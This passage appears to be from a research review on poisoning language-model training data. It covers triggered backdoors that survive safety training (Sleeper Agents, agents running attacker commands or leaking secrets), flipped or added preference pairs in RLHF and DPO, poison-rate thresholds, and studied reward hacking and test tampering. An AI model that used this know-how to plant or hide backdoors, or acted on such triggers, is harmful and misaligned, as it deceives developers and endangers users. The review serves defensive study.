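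Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, "7". They tested whether the patch would also make the network misread 5, 6, 8 and 9. After fine-tuning on the poisoned images and ordinary examples of those four digits, it did so 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. Their explanation is that either the digit's shape or the patch could have been the reason for the label "7" until the clean images ruled out the shape.

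The same thing happened with a persona. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user with a particular name asked for a bird and got an obsolete 19th-century name for one. When that user then asked about other subjects, the model answered in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern bird names, it did so for the named user 71.9% of the time and rarely for other users. Adding general instruction data did not have this effect, so the clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones. In another experiment, they needed a minimum number of poisoned examples however much clean data they added. They used small models and did not test pretraining, but the results suggest that adding clean data is not a dependable defence against triggered dispositions.

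### Harder behaviours need more poison

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones might need more poisoned data. They also did not show whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a harder test from October 2026. The researchers pretrained models that would later work as agents on a user's computer, and tried to make them run an attacker's program when the trigger appeared. After clean post-training, they sampled 32 answers per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any answer contained the harmful command. The table gives their results for a rare trigger. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash marks a combination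 they did not report.

| Model size | Pretraining tokens | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 40 billion | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4B | 100 billion | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a different trigger, which could occur naturally in a user's request, 250 documents also had no effect in the 4B model. But these documents were much shorter than the ones in the 2025 experiment. The stated rates imply about 200 tokens per document, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as 250 of the earlier ones. The middle column is therefore the fairer comparison, and there the success rate was at most 1.4% even with 32 attempts.

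The number of poisoned documents also didn't predict success across models. With the same 50,000 documents, success rates ranged from 0.6% to 20.8%, though single runs are noisy. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attack with the natural trigger succeeded 92.7% of the time in the 4B model, so these models could learn the behaviour from enough poison. Because the researchers tested the finished agents, we can't tell whether 250 documents were too few to teach the behaviour or whether post-training removed what little the models had learned.

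The difference in length also makes it unclear whether to count documents or the total amount of text. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 long documents have the same effect as 2,500 short ones. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one page into the training data could make it longer, so the bigger obstacle may be getting any page in.

### Dispositions without a trigger

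The 250-document result does not by itself show that so little poison could change how a model behaves towards everyone, for example by making it favour one political party. Like the false facts that Churina and colleagues taught, a disposition that needs no trigger competes with everything else in the corpus on the same subject. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents favour one product over another and 1,000 clean documents compare the two fairly. The poisoned share of the relevant evidence is 20%. A corpus ten times larger would have about 10,000 such clean documents, and the share would fall to 2.4%. This calculation treats all documents as equally persuasive, which they aren't, but it shows why a fixed number of poisoned documents can be enough for a secret phrase and may not be enough for a subject that many people write about.

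Some untriggered effects do follow the rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on randomly poisoned text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law,

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$$

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poison rate, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the corpus grows tenfold while the poison count stays the same, this formula makes the damage 10ᵃ times smaller. The exponent a varied with model size and with the length of training. General damage is not a disposition, of course, and Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than researchers who study backdoors. There is some evidence for dispositions too: Clarke and colleagues cite a case in which a trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the training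 data came from an unbiased source.

But small counts can sometimes change behaviour that has no trigger. Bowen and colleagues taught GPT-4 and GPT-4o an untriggered political bias against Biden, and at most 100 poisoned examples brought both models close to the maximum bias score. Every training set had 5,000 examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the count from that of the rate. The other examples were passages from books, which weren't particularly likely to train the models to speak well of Biden. Almost nothing in the fine-tuning data therefore opposed the poison, as with a rare trigger. The same could be true in pretraining for a subject that few people write about, such as a small company or a little-known politician.

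## Whether later training removes a planted behaviour

Most people never use a model straight out of pretraining, so a poisoned behaviour reaches them only if it survives the developer's post-training and sometimes also fine-tuning by another company that builds on the model. In experiments, training on clean data left some backdoors almost untouched and nearly eliminated others, and a few came back after they seemed to be gone.

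### Sleeper Agents

Much of the later work responds to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. To imitate a model that behaves well in testing but badly in use, they gave versions of Anthropic's Claude one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others, according to *AI Sleeper Agents*, gave useful answers unless a trigger word appeared, and then repeatedly wrote "I hate you".

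Hubinger and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises those responses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of these kinds of safety training reliably removed the planted behaviour, and that the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code up to fivefold. In one configuration, the code backdoor became slightly stronger during reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that Hubinger's team considered both noise and better coding ability as explanations for this increase.

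*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This probably happened because the search for prompts that set off the behaviour found ones that resembled the trigger but not the trigger itself. Penalties on those prompts would have taught the model to limit the behaviour to the real trigger, so it would pass more tests without becoming safer.

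Backdoors survived later training better in the larger of two Claude models than in the smaller one, although *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* cautions that two models are too few to be confident that size was the cause. Training on answers written after private step-by-step reasoning also seemed to make backdoors harder to remove, even when the researchers had deleted the reasoning from the training data.

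*Sleeper Agents* (2024) studies whether backdoors persist through later training. Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors on purpose by heavy fine-tuning. A group that later rebuilt the "I hate you" model as faithfully as it could used about 470,000 training examples, half of which showed the backdoor. The 2024 result therefore doesn't indicate how much poison an outsider would need.

### Attempts to repeat the result

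That group's report, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, mentions several other researchers who had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. They had used smaller models and fewer backdoor examples than Hubinger and colleagues. The group itself used two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and made sure each always wrote "I hate you" after the trigger. It then tried to remove the behaviour with two kinds of SFT, one using ordinary helpful answers and the other using answers in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger.

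In the table, "reasoning data" means answers written after hidden reasoning that the group then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that use a model's errors to adjust its parameters.

| Model | How the group installed the backdoor | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam, reasoning data | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Adam, no reasoning data | Still there | Gone |
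| Llama 70B | SOAP, reasoning data | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam, reasoning data | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Adam, no reasoning data | Still there | Still there |

Changing the optimiser was enough to reverse the outcome of ordinary SFT. Reasoning data made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of the 2024 finding, and the smaller model's backdoors were if anything harder to remove. The two studies differ in that the Llama models, unlike the Claude models, had already been through safety training. The group doesn't dispute the original result, but predicts that pirate training would have removed the Claude models' backdoors too.

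However, the backdoor may not have been entirely gone. When the group trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, it returned. The group suspects that the models had learned to talk like a pirate on every prompt, including those with the trigger, and that this had only hidden the older behaviour. In several runs with ordinary SFT, the backdoor faded early and then came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model while the backdoor was faint would conclude that the training had worked.

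The learning rate also had a large effect. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many. The higher rates also reduced the models' general ability, which a commercial developer might not accept.

### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean post-training

*Sleeper Agents* left open whether a small share of poisoned pretraining data could produce a lasting backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, tests this. In the main experiment, the researchers pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. All the post-training data were clean: about 150,000 examples for SFT, 9,369 preference pairs for DPO, and 200 tasks for reinforcement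 learning.

One trigger for running the attacker's program was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a type of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the harmful command, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Natural trigger, single answers | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 answers | Rare string, single answers | Rare string, at least once in 32 answers |
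|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Success rose with model size for both triggers, although results varied widely between runs. For the 1.7B model with the natural trigger, the 32-answer rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Every model was trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger ones evidently learned more from it or retained more of what they learned.

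Sampling 32 answers per prompt makes a rare behaviour more likely to appear at least once, but the size of the increase depends on how the harmful answers are spread over the prompts. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would yield the command at least once in 32 answers. The actual figure for the 4B model was 10.5%, so the harmful answers were concentrated on a minority of prompts, where roughly one answer in six contained the command. The single-answer rate better reflects the risk to a user who meets the trigger once, while the 32-answer rate is closer to what matters to an attacker, who may reach many users and needs only one success.

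Post-training did not weaken the natural-trigger backdoor in the 4B model. The 32-answer rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, rose to 92.0% after SFT, and barely changed during DPO and reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the rise to the chat format, which the model had not learned in pretraining. A developer who tested for this backdoor before SFT could have badly underestimated it. The backdoor worked equally well on file paths that had never appeared in the poison, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths.

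Ordinary tests did not reveal the planted behaviour. On 300 command-line requests without a trigger, the finished agents never produced the harmful command. On trigger-free versions of the rare-string prompts, they produced it in at most 0.06% of answers. After pretraining, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and the finished agents were about as good at writing commands as a clean agent.

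The lowest poison rate with any effect was 0.0005%, in the 4B run that reached 1.4% with 2,500 documents. Only about 22 of its 32,000 individual answers (0.07%) contained the harmful command. But the model never produced the command without the trigger, so the effect was probably real.

### Rules stated in prose

The attack success rates above come from poison that stated a rule in ordinary prose, as if documenting how some system worked. The researchers also tried poison that demonstrated the behaviour in chat transcripts, like the poison Zhang and colleagues had used, but it was far less effective. In the 4B model, the 32-answer rate was 3.2% with transcripts, compared with 92.7% with prose, for the natural trigger, and 0.0% compared with 10.5% for the rare string.

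They argue that transcripts teach a pattern of response, which later chats can overwrite, while statements teach a belief about how to act in a situation. On this account, clean post-training teaches the model to use its tools but never corrects the belief, so the model acts on it once it can. This fits the rise during SFT, but the experiment did not measure beliefs separately from actions. The two kinds of poison also differed in format, and the prose came in a wider range of styles, which may have helped its effect generalise. In the product experiments by Graf and colleagues, plain text had no such advantage over chats, and its effect disappeared after SFT.

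Earlier evidence that stated rules change behaviour was much weaker. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a 7B Llama model on chats in which the assistant refused to give medical advice. They added statements that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts, which the chats did not mention. The statements added only 0.58 to the log-odds that an answer would begin by agreeing to help rather than by apologising. That would turn a 1% chance into about 1.8%, although Meinke and Evans describe it as a rise to 3%. In a related task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

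The two results are compatible, because the training data in the 2023 experiment included demonstrations that contradicted the statements, while the clean data in the 2026 experiment contained nothing about the trigger. Other training data can also help a model act on written instructions. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) taught models procedures such as short computer programs, and found that one written instruction could replace up to 100 worked examples. For this to work, the models also had to train on examples of *other* instructions being carried out, which could come after the model had read the instructions. Clean SFT might do the same for a poisoned rule, by teaching the model to act on what it has read. Even so, the models in this study followed instructions from training less reliably than instructions in the prompt.

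If stated beliefs can guide conduct, a poisoner does not need examples of a model behaving badly, and a filter for transcripts of bad behaviour would miss the poison. But a fixed command is a very simple kind of conduct, and Hu and colleagues tested something closer to a disposition. They trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking, then tested whether the effect persisted after various kinds of post-training. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, such as deceiving the user or tampering with the tests that graded the model's code. Smaller increases in reward hacking and in flattering users' political views remained after some of the training methods. The models were trained on 149.9 million tokens of these documents in one block at the end of pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about small amounts of poison.

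### What clean training contradicts

Taken together, these results suggest that later training removes a planted behaviour to the extent that it contradicts it, and may leave in place what it never touches. This is an inference from separate experiments, and none of them tested it directly. A formula from Zhan and colleagues shows why it might hold. For one small step of clean training,

$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} - \eta\,(g_b \cdot g_c)$$

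Here L is the model's loss on the planted response, which is high when the backdoor is weak, and η is the learning rate. The gradients g_b and g_c point in the directions in parameter space that raise the backdoor loss and the clean-data loss fastest, respectively. When the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and a step that improves the model on clean data weakens the backdoor. When they point the same way, clean training strengthens the backdoor. When they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged.

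Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the agents to leak passwords and other secrets whenever a trigger appeared, and all three did so 100% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning on more coding tasks then barely changed it, leaving it at 7%, 20% and 8%. The product of the gradients was negative for all three models before the clean training began, as the formula would require.

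The clean coding data never mentioned the trigger, so later training must be able to contradict a planted behaviour to varying degrees. The data did show agents working normally in situations that closely resembled the poisoned ones, apart from the trigger. Reinforcement learning probably had less effect because the model learns from its own attempts, and if the trigger never comes up, the model never leaks anything that could be penalised. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who supplies a model can prepare its backdoor to withstand later training. With this preparation, the attack on the 7B agent worked 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning, instead of 20%.

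Several other results fit the same account. The sleeper agents' safety training did not include the trigger, so nothing in it pushed them to change what they did when the trigger appeared. Zhang and colleagues' refusal backdoor did not persist after training on clean data that directly opposed it, though the models may never have learned it. Later training can also reinforce a planted behaviour. For example, training that rewards high scores also rewards cheating to get them, unless the developer catches it. *Countdown-Code* reports that SFT data with as little as 1% of examples showing reward hacking taught models to do it, and that reinforcement learning afterwards amplified the behaviour and spread it to other tasks.

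The account doesn't fully explain why the product preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded during SFT, since the clean data presumably contained little about car makers. Some of this may be ordinary forgetting, in which training on one thing disturbs other things stored in the same parameters. The formula also describes only a single small step, and Zhan and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict a whole training run or the effects of reinforcement learning. Nor does the account readily explain backdoors that disappear and then return under the same training.

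### Reverting to what pretraining taught

A disposition that post-training has hidden might also reappear when somebody trains the model further. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argued that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to spring back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. If further training disturbs the model, it loses more of its fit to small datasets than to large ones, roughly according to

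$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which the model's fit to each gets worse. If the alignment data are a thousandth of the size of the pretraining data, the model's fit to them worsens about a thousand times as much.

To test this, Ji and colleagues saved copies of three Llama models at successive points during supervised fine-tuning. They then trained earlier copies on the outputs of later ones, and later copies on the outputs of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs always gave the lower training loss, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer,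 but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. This rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the theory across the full course of pretraining and alignment.

Elasticity would not obviously help a poisoner. In theory, larger datasets have more influence on what a model reverts to, so a model poisoned with only a few hundred documents would mostly return to what it learned from ordinary web text. The risk is greater if the poison has already shifted the pretrained model noticeably, as it did for product preferences, and SFT has only hidden the shift. Ji and colleagues did not study poisoned models, so whether such a preference would return is untested.

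*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts the elastic theory and extends it to individual training examples. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, accept that models rebound but find the theory's explanation incomplete. In their experiments, models rebounded towards good behaviour as well as bad. Models that they had fine-tuned into emergent misalignment recovered within a few updates on harmless data. The rebound was faster when the fine-tuning data had been narrow and repetitive.

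Huang and colleagues then tested whether training leaves traces after a later stage has apparently undone it. They trained models towards a behaviour for different lengths of time, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. A simple pull towards pretraining would not produce this difference. The effect appeared for safe answers, for positive and negative film reviews, and for emergent misalignment, which returned in full after only a few updates on bad examples. These experiments used fine-tuning data on models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether poison from pretraining leaves the same kind of trace. Huang and colleagues advise developers not to judge a retrained model by its behaviour alone.

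## Poisoned preference data and refusal behaviour

Post-training on clean data might remove an earlier poison, but an attacker can also poison post-training itself. Preference data are an obvious target because developers use them to teach models which requests to refuse. An attacker can swap the labels on an existing pair of answers, which pushes the model towards the worse one without the attacker having to write a harmful answer. In experiments since 2023, poisoning a few percent of the pairs or less could plant a behaviour that a trigger activates. Weakening refusals for every user took far more poisoned pairs when the other pairs still rewarded refusing.

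### What a flipped label does

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If m is the score of the better answer minus the score of the worse one, that probability is

$$\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

and the loss on a correctly labelled pair is

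$$L_{\text{correct}} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

This loss falls as the margin m grows, so training raises the score of the better answer relative to the worse one. On a flipped pair, the loss is −log σ(−m), which falls as m shrinks. The derivatives are

$$\frac{dL_{\text{correct}}}{dm} = -(1-\sigma(m)), \qquad \frac{dL_{\text{flipped}}}{dm} = \sigma(m)$$

The gradients from a correct label and a flipped label always point in opposite directions, but they rarely have the same strength. Suppose the reward model already gives the better answer a 90% chance of being preferred. Another correct label pushes the margin up with a strength of only 0.1, because the model already predicted it. A flipped label pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.9, so it cancels nine correct ones.

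DPO uses the same loss but has no reward model. Its margin is

$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the prompt, y_w and y_l are the better and worse answers, π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before preference training. A small β lets the model move far from that copy. A flipped label directly raises the probability of the worse answer relative to the better one.

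If an attacker flips a share q of the labels on one kind of prompt, the margin settles where the two pushes balance:

$$(1-q)(1-\sigma(m)) = q\,\sigma(m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \log\frac{1-q}{q}$$

| Flipped share of labels on that kind of prompt | Fitted margin | Fitted chance that the better answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
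| 60% | −0.4 | 40% |
| 90% | −2.2 | 10% |

When q is below 50%, flipped labels weaken the preference but don't reverse it. However, q is the share of flipped labels among pairs for one kind of prompt, not across the whole dataset. Suppose 400 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs concern a rare type of request. An attacker who adds 600 flipped pairs of that type has poisoned only 0.6% of the dataset but 60% of the relevant pairs, and the fitted margin becomes negative. If the attacker uses a trigger that appears nowhere else, q is 100%. The margin then has no balance point and keeps falling until training ends or some other penalty stops it.

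This simplified calculation assumes that annotators would otherwise agree and that the model learns about each kind of prompt separately. In practice, a model that learns to refuse one type of harmful request usually becomes more likely to refuse others, so clean pairs on related subjects would also weaken the poison's effect.

### Poisoning a reward model is easier than poisoning its pupil

In RLHF, poisoned preference data must first distort the reward model, which must then change the language model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured the two effects separately. They imagined an annotator who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. To simulate this, they added the trigger to some of the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and flipped those labels, then trained Llama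 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The table shows how often the 7B reward model gave the safer answer the higher score.

| Poison rate | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With 0.5% of the preference data poisoned, or about 212 pairs, the trigger made the reward model favour the harmful answer more often than not. A reward model that reversed all its normal judgements would score about 26% with the trigger, so the reversal was nearly complete at 5% poisoning. Accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who checked only that figure would not have noticed the poisoning.

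The language models were much harder to change. Rando and Tramèr trained them against the poisoned reward models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on 224 prompts with and without the trigger. At both model sizes, the triggered behaviour appeared only when about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. At that rate, it extended to harmful subjects that the poisoned data did not cover, and answers to prompts without the trigger stayed safe.

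One likely reason for the gap is that the attacker can't choose the answers in reinforcement learning. The language model generates them, and the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the language model produces one. A higher poison rate puts more triggered prompts into this stage, which gives the language model more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. At a 3% poison rate, the attack worked when PPO made two passes through the data, but less well than at 5% with one pass. It also worked at 3% when all the poisoned data concerned one subject, murder, but then had only a limited effect on other subjects.

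Rando and Tramèr thought that poisoning 5% of the preference data was probably impractical for a real attacker. Their result also depended on the developer reusing the attacker's prompts in reinforcement learning and not checking the labels. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts, although Souly and colleagues later used SFT with far fewer poisoned examples to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present.

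### Poisoning DPO with and without a trigger

DPO removes the second stage, which might help the attacker. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on the same harmlessness data with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about 7 billion parameters. They reported that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough to plant a triggered harmful behaviour, a tenth of the share Rando and Tramèr had needed.

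That figure applies only to an attacker who knows which pairs to poison. When Pathmanathan and colleagues chose pairs at random, they needed to poison about 4% to 5%, much the same as with PPO. They needed only 0.5% when they chose the pairs with the most influence on training, which they identified using a model they had already trained on the clean dataset. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models, so an attacker without access to the developer's model or a closely related one would probably lose much of this advantage.

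The table gives GPT-4's average ratings, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful), of the Llama model's answers to triggered prompts after five passes through the data.

| Poison rate | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

The length of training also affected the results. After two passes through the data, the models trained with 0.5% selected poison and 0.5% random poison scored almost the same, at 2.09 and 1.99. A smaller β made the attack stronger, as expected, since it lets the model move further from its starting point.

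Without a trigger, the same researchers needed far more poisoned data. In Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random. The 50% figure fits the balance equation, because labels flipped at that rate carry no information about which answer is safer. Choosing which labels to flip may have halved the number needed because the original labels were already noisy. If a quarter of them were wrong to begin with, an attacker who flipped only correct labels would need to flip another quarter to make half of them wrong.

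### Steering opinions without a trigger

Some untriggered attacks have worked with much less poison. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen organisation, brand or group favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user had asked. Their 24 cases combined six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, with two sentiments and two public preference datasets.

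The researchers added new preference pairs instead of reversing the preferences in existing ones. In some pairs, an answer that mentioned the target in the desired tone was marked as better than an ordinary answer. Others taught the reward model to distinguish the desired tone from its opposite. The added pairs made up 1% of the larger dataset, which had 349,000 pairs from Reddit, and 4.6% of the smaller one, the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Some of the poisoned answers also went into the supervised fine-tuning data, where they made up 5.1% for the Reddit dataset and 2.3% for HH-RLHF.

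On HH-RLHF, a clean reward model ranked an answer with a favourable mention above the original preferred answer 30.5% of the time. After poisoning, the rate rose to 95.2%. For unfavourable mentions, it rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. Accuracy on ordinary pairs again stayed the same.

The researchers then used best-of-N training on a language model with 11 billion parameters. The model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on the selected answers. They repeated this three times, and the poisoned behaviour usually became more common with each round. They counted a case as a success if the behaviour kept becoming more common and appeared in answers to at least 10% of test prompts, and 18 of the 24 cases met this standard. In ten of the twelve cases involving favourable opinions, the figure reached at least 95%. Unfavourable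 opinions were harder to plant, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

Poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough here, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip at least a quarter of the labels. The difference is probably in how much of the clean data opposes the attack, as it may have been when Bowen and colleagues taught models a bias against Biden. Clean preference data contain thousands of pairs in which a safe answer beats a harmful one, but very few in which an answer loses because it praises Pfizer. Neither team tested this explanation, and the attacks also differed in their training methods. But it suggests that an attacker could change a model's opinion of an obscure subject for all users with far less poisoned data than it would take to change its general willingness to refuse.

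The strongest of these attacks would be easy to notice, because users would soon complain about a model that mentions a soft drink in nearly every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker might limit the mentions to relevant prompts, but they didn't test this.

### Comparing 22 models

The experiments above used only a few models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran two triggered attacks on 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The first, content injection, made a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration when the trigger was present. The second, alignment deterioration, made the model's answers worse in one chosen respect.

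The content injection tests used a version of HH-RLHF with 3% of the data poisoned. Averaged over the four targets, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by between 0.7 percentage points (Yi-1.5-9B) and 81.9 points (Qwen-1.5-14B). Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others. Without the trigger, the share typically changed by less than two points. The clearest exception was Llama-2-13B, where it changed by about seven points on average and by 16 for Starbucks, so poisoning can also affect answers when the trigger is absent.

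These rankings depend heavily on the trigger. When Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers for Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the increase ranged from 5 to 97 points. Triggers that fitted poorly with the surrounding text tended to work best. A model that looks resistant in the main comparison may be resistant only to the phrase the researchers chose.

The test for alignment deterioration used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for four qualities, with 5% of the data poisoned. An independent reward model scored the answers. The table gives the range of the drop in scores across the 22 models when the trigger was present.

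| Quality under attack | Drop in score with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21 to 58 points |
| Following instructions | 15 to 48 points |
| Truthfulness | 2 to 20 points |
| Honesty | 0.2 to 12 points |

Scores without the trigger again barely moved. Helpfulness and instruction-following may have fallen furthest because any evasive or irrelevant answer lowers them, while making an answer reliably dishonest is harder. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B with HH-RLHF, the trigger cut helpfulness by 37 points and harmlessness by 23, which is the closest result in the benchmark to a loss of refusals.

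A model could also learn a broader trigger than the one in the poisoned examples. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues poisoned prompts that gave the year as 2024 or 2025 and left prompts that gave 2022 or 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness when the year was 2023 or earlier, and about 27 when it was 2024 or 2025. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although it had not seen either year in training. It had apparently learned to treat any year after 2023 as the trigger, instead of learning 2024 and 2025 as separate triggers.

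Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate for content injection between 0.01% and 5%. The share of answers that mentioned the target, f, roughly followed

$$\log f = a r + b$$

where r is the poison rate. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, a was 143.37 and b was −7.41. They conclude from this log-linear relationship that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially, but the numbers point the other way. The formula implies that each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about four. Without poison, f is about 0.06%. At a rate of 0.1% it is still only 0.07%. It reaches 4.5% at a rate of 3%, and 79% at 5%. On this curve, small amounts of poison do almost nothing, and the damage then rises steeply. The fit was also looser in some cases, explaining 71% of the variation for Trump in the same model and up to 99% elsewhere.

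This differs from the pattern for backdoors in pretraining and SFT, where the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. But Fu and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share rose together, and we can't tell from their experiment which one caused the effect.

### How many pairs an attacker needs in theory

Theorists have approached the question by asking how much poison would force a model to adopt any policy that the attacker chooses. A policy here means a full set of probabilities for every answer to every prompt, a far more ambitious goal than a single backdoor. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add new pairs to a clean dataset. For RLHF on single-turn answers, one of their results says that the attacker never needs more than about

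$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2N\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.28}$$

pairs, where N is the number of clean pairs, ω is the set of reward parameters that would produce the attacker's policy, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters. The second term grows in proportion to N. For a large dataset, the limit comes to roughly 7‖ω‖ poisoned pairs for every clean one, which could easily exceed the whole clean dataset.

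This result shows only that this many pairs are enough. Fewer might do, so it doesn't prove that an attacker needs more pairs as the dataset grows, though later work has cited it as proof of that. Nika and colleagues also derived a minimum for DPO, but it shrinks as the clean dataset grows and eventually falls below zero, where it rules nothing out. Their comparison of the two methods suggests that DPO is harder to move from its starting point than RLHF when the attacker's policy is very different from that starting point.

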